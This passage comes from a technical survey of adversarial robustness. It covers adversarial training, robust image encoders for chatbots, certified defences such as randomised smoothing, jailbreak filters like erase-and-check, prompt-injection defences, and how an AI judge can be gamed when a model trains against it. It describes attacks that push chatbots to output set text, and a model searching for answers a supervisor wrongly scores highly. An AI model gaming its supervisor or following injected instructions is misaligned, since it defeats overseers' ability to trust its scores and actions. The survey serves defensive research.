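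Part of that improvement may have come simply from stopping training earlier. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported that adversarial training overfits badly. Robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, but on new images it peaks partway through training and then falls. Ordinary training of large networks usually shows no such decline. When they kept the version of the network from near the peak, the original method did about as well as TRADES. RobustBench lists their network, which is wider than the one used for TRADES, at 53.42%.

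Overfitting suggests that the networks need more training images, which fits the theory of Schmidt and others that robust classifiers need many more examples than ordinary ones. Extra data can raise both clean and robust accuracy, which adjusting $\beta$ cannot do. Of two networks of the same design from October 2020, the one trained without extra data had 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one trained with it had 91.10% and 65.87%.

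CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers began to produce more with image generators. A generator trained on only those images can supply endless variations, though no new photographs, and a network trained on each variation only once has little chance to memorise it. Even on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports overfitting during adversarial training and gains from generated images.

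### How far scale goes on CIFAR-10

By early 2024 the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, on a task where ordinary networks made almost no mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computation would close the gap. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss. For images as good as real ones, the main formula is

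$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is now the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of images, and the other letters are fitted constants ($\beta$ here has nothing to do with TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

According to the formulas, the previous record-holder was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same amount of computation on more images, beat it by about one point. The largest run took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

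The long-range predictions were much less encouraging. Robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the largest run. The exact figure deserves little trust because it is extrapolated so far. A safer conclusion is that robust accuracy was rising very slowly with computation, at least with the methods of 2024.

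To find out why errors would remain even with unlimited data, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The three labelled about 64% of these images correctly on average. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

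Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues used the answers of the three people and GPT-4 to judge 727 of the images invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had turned the image into a fairly clear picture of another animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

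The 90% is a rough estimate, because the three people all belonged to the research team and images of 32 by 32 pixels are hard to read. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, not people, so the comparison of human and machine robustness is imperfect. Still, the result shows that a limit of 8/255 does not always preserve the content of a small image, and that 100% is the wrong target for this test. Invalid images do not explain most of the errors, since the network still misclassified about a fifth of the valid ones.

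### The best current scores and what they cost

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with undefended classifiers. The table lists the leading robust model in each category as of July 2026, alongside the best clean accuracy of any undefended model.

| Test and limit on the attack | Leading robust model, clean | Leading robust model, under AutoAttack | Best undefended model, clean |
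|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

An undefended network would score at or near 0% under these attacks. The ranking may understate what is now possible, because its newest models date from 2024. In 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reported 71.54% under AutoAttack on ImageNet, but that model is not in the ranking and its score may not be directly comparable with the scores there.

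All four leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which Amini and colleagues add to a network after its adversarial training. It replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small disturbances. On CIFAR-10 this adds about 1.6 points to the 73.71% achieved by the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that network first. The 1.6-point gain deserves some caution, because replacing a range of values with a constant can hide gradients, as several defences did in 2018.

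Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by less than the gaps in the table suggest, because the best undefended models are often larger and were trained on far more data. Bunzel also compared robust models with undefended ones of the same design. The robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Tsipras and others argued in 2018 that some of this loss is unavoidable, and a small example with invented numbers shows how. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and one strong feature equals it 95% of the time. A thousand weak features each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 100 times the label and a standard deviation of about 32, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

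If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, each weak feature's mean can move from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$, and the sum is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Without an attack, this robust classifier is 4.9 points less accurate than the sum. More data wouldn't close the gap, because the weak features carry real information that the attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues found the same kind of feature in photographs.

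For photographs, nobody knows how much of the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable and how much comes from having too few images or too small a network. The trend suggests the avoidable part has been large. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, and the gap to the best undefended model of the time fell from 25 points to under 14. These averages depend on which models researchers submitted, but in the controlled comparison from 2020, extra data raised both clean and robust accuracy, which supports the same conclusion.

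The limited experiments on network size suggest that adversarial training still lowers accuracy in large networks. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), larger networks lost less accuracy to adversarial training, but the best undefended ones were still clearly more accurate. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found a loss of about 10 points on ImageNet, even for fairly large networks. Changes to the training method alone have tended to bring smaller gains. *Generalist++* (2025), for instance, raised the clean accuracy of a robust ImageNet network from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points.

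### Attacks that differ from the training attack

A network trained to resist one set of changes does not necessarily resist others. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the changes went slightly past that limit. No classifier could withstand very large changes, since an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any picture a uniform grey. The classifier did keep significant resistance to changes limited by Euclidean distance, so some robustness carries over.

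Adversarial training gives varying and usually insufficient protection against types of attack not used in training. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it mainly protects against the types that were used. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several distance measures and found an average gap of 23.5 points for the worst measure. A developer can train on several kinds of change to the input at once, but has to list them in advance.

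Many realistic attacks fall outside every ball in the RobustBench table, so the scores don't show whether a model would withstand them. A sticker covering 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 values by their full range, for a Euclidean distance of up to 8.7, compared with the usual limit of 0.5. If a slight rotation moves a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel, the values along that edge change by 255/255, about 32 times the usual limit, though a person sees the same object. Someone who can submit any image, such as a new photograph from an odd angle, need not start from an original, so there is no distance to limit.

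### Robust encoders for models that read images and text

Most chatbots that accept images contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. Many open systems took their encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can also classify pictures without further training, by comparing each one with short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP's accuracy under a 4/255 attack is zero, and a chatbot that uses its encoder has the same weakness.

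Two early remedies briefly applied adversarial training on ImageNet to the finished encoder. TeCoA trains it to match attacked images with the text of the correct label. FARE uses no labels and trains it to produce nearly the same output for an attacked image as the original encoder did for the clean one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, instead trained an encoder, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start, using about a billion images from the web.

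The table shows accuracy on clean images, then under a 4/255 attack. The task in Stanford Cars is to identify a car's model. For the last column, Wang and colleagues built each encoder into LLaVA, an open chatbot that accepts images, and asked it questions about pictures.

| Encoder | ImageNet | Stanford Cars | Questions to LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% | 71.5% / 0.3% |
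| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 37.8% / 8.5% | 61.8% / 31.3% |
| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 63.8% / 12.7% | 66.4% / 30.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 91.7% / 88.0% | 74.8% / 59.6% |

TeCoA and FARE did reasonably well on ImageNet, which they had trained on, but lost much of CLIP's ability on other datasets. Wang and colleagues suspect that their short training made them overfit to ImageNet. ΔCLIP largely avoided this loss, but it is also a larger network trained on different data, so the table does not show how much of its advantage comes from adversarial training at scale. ΔCLIP still did badly on satellite pictures, scoring 37.8% on clean images, compared with 61.4% for the original CLIP, and 5.0% under attack.

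Training took a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips and used more than five billion samples, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training usually adds five to ten times the compute of ordinary CLIP training, which already requires a lot. This is why earlier methods applied only a short round of adversarial training to a finished model.

They then trained the chatbot itself on attacked images. Its accuracy on the questions under a stronger 8/255 attack rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 74.8% to 69.5%, so the trade-off reappeared. The same training made a chatbot with the original CLIP encoder useless, which suggests this second stage works only if the encoder is already robust.

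In another test the attacker tried to make the chatbot output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's shares. With changes of up to 16/255, twice the largest size used in training, the attack always worked on the undefended chatbot. It worked in 65% of attempts with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with the chatbot trained on 8/255 attacks. There were only 60 attempts per model, and TeCoA's score overstates its robustness because its chatbot often ignored the picture. None of this training covers attacks through typed text, which need their own version of the method.

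### Who needs a robust model

With costs like these, most organisations may do better without adversarial training. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make this case with a simple calculation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, that attacks do nothing to the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having only if

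$$z<Ap.$$

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 points of accuracy and still match the ordinary model overall. Current robust models lose far more.

The assumption that attacks never succeed against the robust model is generous. In the CIFAR-10 figures from July 2026, the robust model is 5.9 points less accurate than the standard model on ordinary inputs and about 75 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it breaks even when about 7% of inputs are attacks. Few services are attacked nearly that often. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the break-even rate falls to about 1 input in 1,300. The choice between the models therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the error rate. Raff and colleagues accept that in a case such as loan fraud the costs may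 differ by orders of magnitude.

They also argue that real attacks are harder than laboratory ones. Attackers rarely have the model's weights, and in one realistic evaluation, attacks worked at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge, compared with 100% with full knowledge. A person who wears a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition may attract a guard's attention. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans could more easily alter the written diagnosis. Companies can often reduce the risk more cheaply by requiring users to register, having people check random samples of the model's decisions, or retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working.

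This seems right for many businesses, but the argument depends on the attacker having little access and few attempts. Raff and colleagues name two situations where it fails. In the first, a company ships the model to its users, as antivirus makers do. Researchers took apart the product of one such company, Cylance, and found text that made malicious files look harmless when added to them. Robust training was one of the few remedies available. In the second, someone has stolen the model or its training data. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives every attacker the same access from the first day.

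The calculation also changes when one AI system trains against another's judgement. The search for errors in that judgement is then part of normal use, so $p$ may be close to 1 even though nobody intends an attack.

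## Defences with a mathematical guarantee, from 2018

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance of an input alters a classifier's answer. A better attack therefore cannot lower certified accuracy, though it can lower the measured robustness of a network defended by adversarial training, which comes with no such proof.

The proof covers one classifier, one input and one set of changes. It shows that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that calls every picture a cat never changes its answer, so all its answers have valid certificates at any distance. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%, because that measure counts only correct answers.

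Certificates can also help after a classifier is deployed, when nobody knows whether an incoming image has been altered. Suppose the classifier certifies that every image within a distance $R$ of the one it received would get the same label. If an attacker altered the original image by less than $R$, the original would also have received that label.

### Bounds propagated through the layers

The first methods for certifying neural networks tried to calculate everything a network could output for a given set of inputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, divide these methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method determines whether a damaging change to the input exists, usually with a general-purpose solver for logic or optimisation problems. In 2019, exact methods worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal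 values. A conservative method either proves that no damaging change exists or reaches no conclusion, which can happen even when the network is robust.

The simplest conservative method computes with ranges instead of single numbers. It starts with the range of values the attacker can give each pixel, works out the lowest and highest value each unit in the first layer could take, and does the same for each later layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the method certifies the label.

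These ranges get too wide because the method doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose a pixel $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, one unit computes $2x$, another computes $2x-0.5$, and the output is the first minus the second. The true output is always 0.5, but the method calculates a range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the first unit and 0.3 to 0.7 for the second, which gives an output range of 0.1 to 0.9. If a positive output means "cat", the method can still certify the label. But if the attacker can move $x$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the calculated output range grows to between $-0.3$ and 1.3, and the method can no longer rule out a negative output.

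In a deep network, this excess can build up from layer to layer. More careful methods track some of the dependencies, and training can also push a network towards weights for which the bounds are tight. In 2018 Wong and others found that their version of this training was so restrictive that many weights became zero. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 no method of this kind had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, still say that deterministic methods scale poorly to large models.

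### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box. Lecuyer and others proposed it as a certified defence, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest guarantee that the method allows. It turns an ordinary base classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which labels an image as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of each copy.
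2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often, or abstain if the vote is too close.

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the top label, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

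where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.326$.

For example, suppose the noise level is 0.5 and the top label has a probability of at least 0.99. The other labels together then have a probability of at most 0.01. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx-2.326$, the radius is $0.25\times(2.326+2.326)\approx1.16$.

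The reason this works is that when an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, and the top label can lose votes only where they differ. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier has a single flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the top label's probability falls from $p_A$ to

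$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.5 could lower the probability from 99% to about 91%, and a shift of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, at which point the vote may change. The argument doesn't depend on how the base classifier works inside, so the network can be any size. This made smoothing the first certified defence to work on ImageNet.

### What smoothing costs

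Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate depends on sampling. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 new ones to estimate its probability. They needed new copies because the label that won the first vote may have won partly by luck. About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 are enough to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the true probability is at least 0.99.

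Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. At that speed, the 50,000 images in the standard validation set would take 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Using fewer copies lowers the maximum radius that can be certified, even if every copy gets the same label. With a noise level of 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the maximum is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.60 for 10,000, and 1.91 for 100,000.

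Labelling an image without certifying it is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on only 1%. An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. The system then gives no answer, even though the ideal smoothed classifier would still give the right one.

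At 99.9% confidence, there is up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and note that greater confidence requires many more noisy copies of each image. The chance of error seems a weaker objection than it sounds, because reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a billion lowers the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify only from 1.91 to 1.77. Keeping the full 1.91 would take about three times as many copies. The computation required is a more serious objection, since each image needs tens of thousands of passes through the model.

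### Denoisers and extra training

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures, so the model needed no further training. They matched the smoothing noise to a noise level in the diffusion model, removed the noise in one step and passed the result to an ordinary classifier.

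The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three radii, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | not reported |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The gain was large at small radii and almost disappeared at radius 3, where the best network trained specially for smoothing reached 23.4%. A large radius needs a lot of noise, and a denoiser may then invent details that belong to a different kind of object. Running the full diffusion process in many steps made this worse, because it produced sharper pictures that were less faithful to the original. (A more recent sampler that adds no new noise at each step did better than the one-step method on CIFAR-10.)

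The classifier had also been trained on more data than earlier ones, which might explain part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, a classifier pretrained on a larger collection had 63.0% certified accuracy, compared with 55.7% for one trained only on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10-only classifier reached 63.8% after brief further training on denoised images, so the extra data wasn't essential.

Two later papers tried to improve that extra training, and both keep the Euclidean guarantee. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) uses the classifier's confidence to find denoised images that have lost their original content, and excludes them from the training. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the approach to CLIP, using a few generated images instead of the original training data.

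### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Every method so far uses one noise level for all images, which forces a choice between certifying more images at small radii and certifying more at large radii. With a noise level of 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and none at radius 1. With a noise level of 1, they certified 50.0% at radius 0.5 and 42.0% at radius 1.

Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each image, which is risky because an attacker who alters the image might also change the noise level. They prove that the usual guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant throughout the certified ball, and they use a second smoothed classifier to certify that it is. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The method takes about 60% more computation per prediction than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, at radii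 from 0.5 to 1, its certified accuracy was between 15.6% and 20.0% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods with variable noise.

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, vary the amount of noise between pixels. Adding more noise to an unimportant background and less to the object can preserve more of the picture. The certified region then stretches to allow larger changes to the noisier pixels. Hong and colleagues report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii, but a stretched region may not contain the whole ball that an older method certifies, because the pixel with the least noise limits the size of the largest ball that fits inside.

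Other work aims to reduce the number of passes. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once and approximate how noise would affect its output, treating most of the network as linear near the image. They report almost ten times less computation per image, and speeds up to 494 times higher on small devices. Their confidence interval accounts for random sampling from the approximation. It may not hold for the real network if the approximation is poor, though they offer a theoretical argument that the certificate is valid. The original method doesn't need such an argument because it samples the network itself.

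Small changes to the procedure can invalidate a certificate, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show for systems that discard some noisy copies, such as those on which the classifier has low confidence. Suppose a system discards nine copies out of ten, and 90% of the remaining ones vote "cat". It is tempting to put 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula, which gives a radius of $1.28\sigma$. But only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled "cat". If the remaining 1% all voted "dog", the valid radius is

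$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(0.09)-\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\Big)\approx0.49\sigma.$$

The first calculation is wrong because an attacker who alters the image also changes which copies the system discards. Khilji and colleagues examined a published system with a confidence filter and found that labels changed inside radii calculated this way. To correct the calculation, the system only has to count the discarded copies in the total, which requires no extra passes. A proof protects a system only if the system does exactly what the proof assumes, and here one plausible shortcut was enough to invalidate the guarantee.

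### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

The other way to get a certificate is to build a network whose output can't change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Kd$. For a classifier that answers "cat" when its score $f(x)$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative, the score has to reach zero before the label can change. The certified radius is therefore

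$$R=\frac{|f(x)|}{K}.$$

A score of 0.8 certifies a radius of 0.8 if the constant is 1, but only 0.08 if the constant is 10. With more than two classes, the calculation is repeated for the top class against each of the others, and the smallest radius is the certified one. Computing a certificate takes one pass through the network, and the result can be false only because of programming or rounding errors.

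A useful value of $K$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit, but it can be far too high. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.1, the product is about 21, and a score of 0.8 certifies only changes smaller than 0.04. The network may be much less sensitive than that, since the layers rarely all stretch the same change by their full amount.

Researchers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so the product of the layers' constants is also 1. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters.

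Hu and colleagues found a faster way to update the matrices so that they stay orthogonal. They also used a shift, which moves some of the network's internal values one position sideways, up or down, in place of the usual filters that combine neighbouring parts of an image. They proved that, among filters of a common type, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances. Using these changes, they trained LipNeXt networks with one and two billion parameters.

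The table compares Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results with those of two earlier networks. They trained a separate LipNeXt network for each radius, so the two results in a LipNeXt row come from different networks.

| Network | Parameters | Radius 1, clean / certified | Radius 36/255, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% / 14.2% | 45.6% / 35.0% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | not reported | 52.3% / 40.7% |
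| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2% / 21.1% | 55.9% / 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% / 22.4% | 57.0% / 41.2% |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was about eight points higher than LiResNet's. At radius 36/255, it was only half a point higher than BRONet's. LipNeXt had 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but used no generated images. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added about one point at each radius. So larger networks help, which earlier work had struggled to show, but the gains from size alone look modest.

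In 2022, smoothing with a diffusion model already reached 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1, more than twice LipNeXt's figure, with much higher clean accuracy. However, that system used classifiers pretrained on more data and needed 10,000 passes for each certificate. For now, deterministic certificates that take only one pass come with a large loss of accuracy.

### How small the certified changes are

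A Euclidean distance of 1 allows an attacker to change one colour value by its full range, 100 values by about 25/255 each, or 1,000 values by about 8/255. Spread over all 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture, it comes to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx0.0026\approx\frac{0.66}{255}$$

per value, less than one step of an ordinary digital image. At the smaller radius of 36/255, the figure is about 0.09/255.

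The usual ImageNet test of adversarial training allows every value to change by up to 4/255, which can add up to a Euclidean length of about 6.1. A Euclidean certificate would need at least that radius to cover every attack in the test, and that is twice the largest radius in the table of smoothing results. The leading adversarially trained network's 62% at 4/255 and smoothing's 54.3% at radius 1 therefore measure robustness to quite different sets of changes.

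Certified accuracy is clearly lower than accuracy under attack where both have been measured at the same limit. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the leading network in RobustBench keeps 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Carlini and colleagues reported a best certified accuracy of 65.5%. These are different networks from different years, so the gap could reflect weaker certified networks, proofs that understate robustness, or attacks that AutoAttack misses. Missed attacks are probably not the main reason, because the adversarially trained networks have held up well under stronger attacks.

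### Certificates for text

A certificate for text needs a list of allowed changes instead of a ball, and word substitutions are the easiest to define. In 2019, Jia and others gave each word a fixed set of similar words and passed ranges through the network to cover every combination. If each word in a 100-word film review has five alternatives, there are more than $10^{77}$ versions, and the method checks them all with about as much computation as a few ordinary passes. The certificate does not cover an added sentence, a different word order or a synonym missing from the list. As with images, the ranges also get too wide in large networks.

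Smoothing has a simple version for text, which hides words instead of adding noise. Levine and Feizi developed the idea for image pixels, and Zeng and others applied it to text in 2021. Suppose the system hides each word independently with probability $q$, classifies many such copies and takes a vote. An attacker who replaces $k$ words has no effect on a copy that hides all of them, which happens with probability $q^k$. The top label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most $1-q^k$, and it keeps its majority if

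$$p_A-(1-q^k)>\tfrac12.$$

If the top label wins 99% of the time, hiding 90% of the words certifies the result against up to six replaced words. Hiding 70% certifies it against only one, and hiding half certifies it against none. A classifier can often recognise an angry review from five words out of fifty, but it can't check a proof or a contract that way, since one missing word may reverse the meaning.

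Other versions delete parts of the text, which extends the guarantee to insertions and deletions. Huang and others used this in 2023 to certify malware detectors against a limited number of edits. Certification again takes many passes through the model. With 10,000 passes over a 1,000-word document, a large language model processes ten million words to certify one answer.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and others proposed in 2023, was designed to protect a filter for harmful requests from attacks that add a string of apparent nonsense to a request. The system removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, runs the filter on each version, and blocks the request if the filter flags any of them. If the limit is 20 tokens and an attacker has added no more than that to the end of a request, one of the versions is the original, so the system is certain to block the altered request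 if the filter flags the original.

This takes 21 checks. If the attacker can insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, it takes 1,811. If the added tokens can be scattered, it takes about $7\times10^{20}$, which is too many to run. More checks also mean more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts would flag about 19% of harmless prompts if the 21 checks were independent, though the real figure should be lower because the versions are so similar.

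SmoothLLM, which Robey and others proposed in the same year, has a weaker guarantee. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and follows the majority of the model's responses. The proof assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. This is plausible for nonsense strings found by computer search, but it fails for persuasive requests in plain English, which still make sense with a few typing errors.

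None of these certificates covers paraphrase, which can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning. A limit on changes large enough to allow that would also include many sentences with unrelated meanings, for which the answer should change. Measuring the distance between a language model's vectors for two texts doesn't solve this. Two paraphrases may have quite different vectors, and nobody has a reliable way to define a region that contains all the texts with one meaning and no others.

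The methods described here give guarantees only for inputs close to a particular original input. A free-form jailbreak has no original text to measure from, so a certificate would have to show that no prompt can make the model give the forbidden output.

### What a certificate can say about an AI supervisor

A system can also get a guarantee from the ordinary code around a language model. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes a system that gives every input a trust level based on its source, from the operator's instructions at the highest level to web pages at the lowest. Fixed code then selects the task and allows or blocks outside actions, such as sending an email, using only inputs that are trusted enough. Because there are finitely many trust levels, Shkolnikov can check every case and prove that text from an untrusted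 source never changes the task or authorises an action. Paraphrasing the text makes no difference, because the code doesn't look at the wording.

The proof doesn't cover what the model writes. Shkolnikov tested that part separately, by having the language model itself strip instructions out of untrusted text before answering. With a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the share of injected instructions that failed rose from 27% to 94%. The share was 87% when attackers adapted to the defence. These figures come from tests rather than a proof, so a better attack could lower them.

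The distinction matters a great deal for an AI judge. When an assistant summarises a web page, the worst result may be an action that the code can block, such as forwarding private email. When a judge grades an essay, the harm is a wrong grade, and the model writes the grade. The code can guarantee that the essay doesn't change the judge's task or delete any files, but not that the essay gets the mark it deserves.

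Erase-and-check could be adapted to give a judge a limited guarantee. The judge would score an answer 21 times, with 0 to 20 tokens removed from the end, and report the lowest score. Appending up to 20 tokens to a finished answer then couldn't raise its score above what the judge gave the original, because the original is one of the versions scored. However, an honest answer may lose marks when its last sentence matters. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the original score was right.

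Certificates are most useful to a supervisor when someone else controls a small, known part of its input. A screenshot monitor could have a certificate against faint changes to the pixels, and a malware detector could have one against a limited number of edits to a file. In both cases, there is an original input, and the verdict on it is worth preserving.

A model that trains against a supervisor usually writes the whole output itself, so there may be no original input for a certificate to protect. If the supervisor scores a bad answer highly, a certificate proves only that slightly different versions of it would also score highly. Requiring a certificate before accepting a score would still exclude errors that depend on an exact string, which might remove some of the strangest ones. Training could then push the model towards bad answers that the supervisor scores highly in every nearby version.

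Certificates based on sampling also need a stricter error limit in such a search. A 0.1% chance of error applies to one input chosen before the random sampling starts. If training tries a million outputs, up to 1,000 could get false certificates on average, and the search may select those because they score well. If the chance of error were limited to one in a billion for each output, the chance of any false certificate among the million would be at most 0.1%.

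## Whether more capable systems are more robust, from 2022

One hope is that adversarial inputs work because models are weak. If a network mistakes an altered image of a cat for a dog because it has learned only a crude representation of cats, a better network should be harder to fool. Models would then become more robust as they improve, without developers working on robustness separately.

The claim that more capable models are "more robust" can mean three things. It can mean that larger models better resist a fixed attack, such as a list of jailbreaks written last year. It can mean that an attacker who keeps adapting still succeeds but needs more queries or computation. Or it can mean that no allowed input causes a failure. A new spam filter could be more robust in the first two senses but not the third if it stopped every message in last year's archive and doubled the time a spammer needs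 to write one that gets through.

### The attack on KataGo

The clearest test of this hope comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays far better than any human, whereas the language models of the time were worse than people at many tasks. Go is also a zero-sum game, in which one player's win is the other's loss, and KataGo learned it by playing against itself. This self-play is a kind of adversarial training, and in such games idealised versions of it provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

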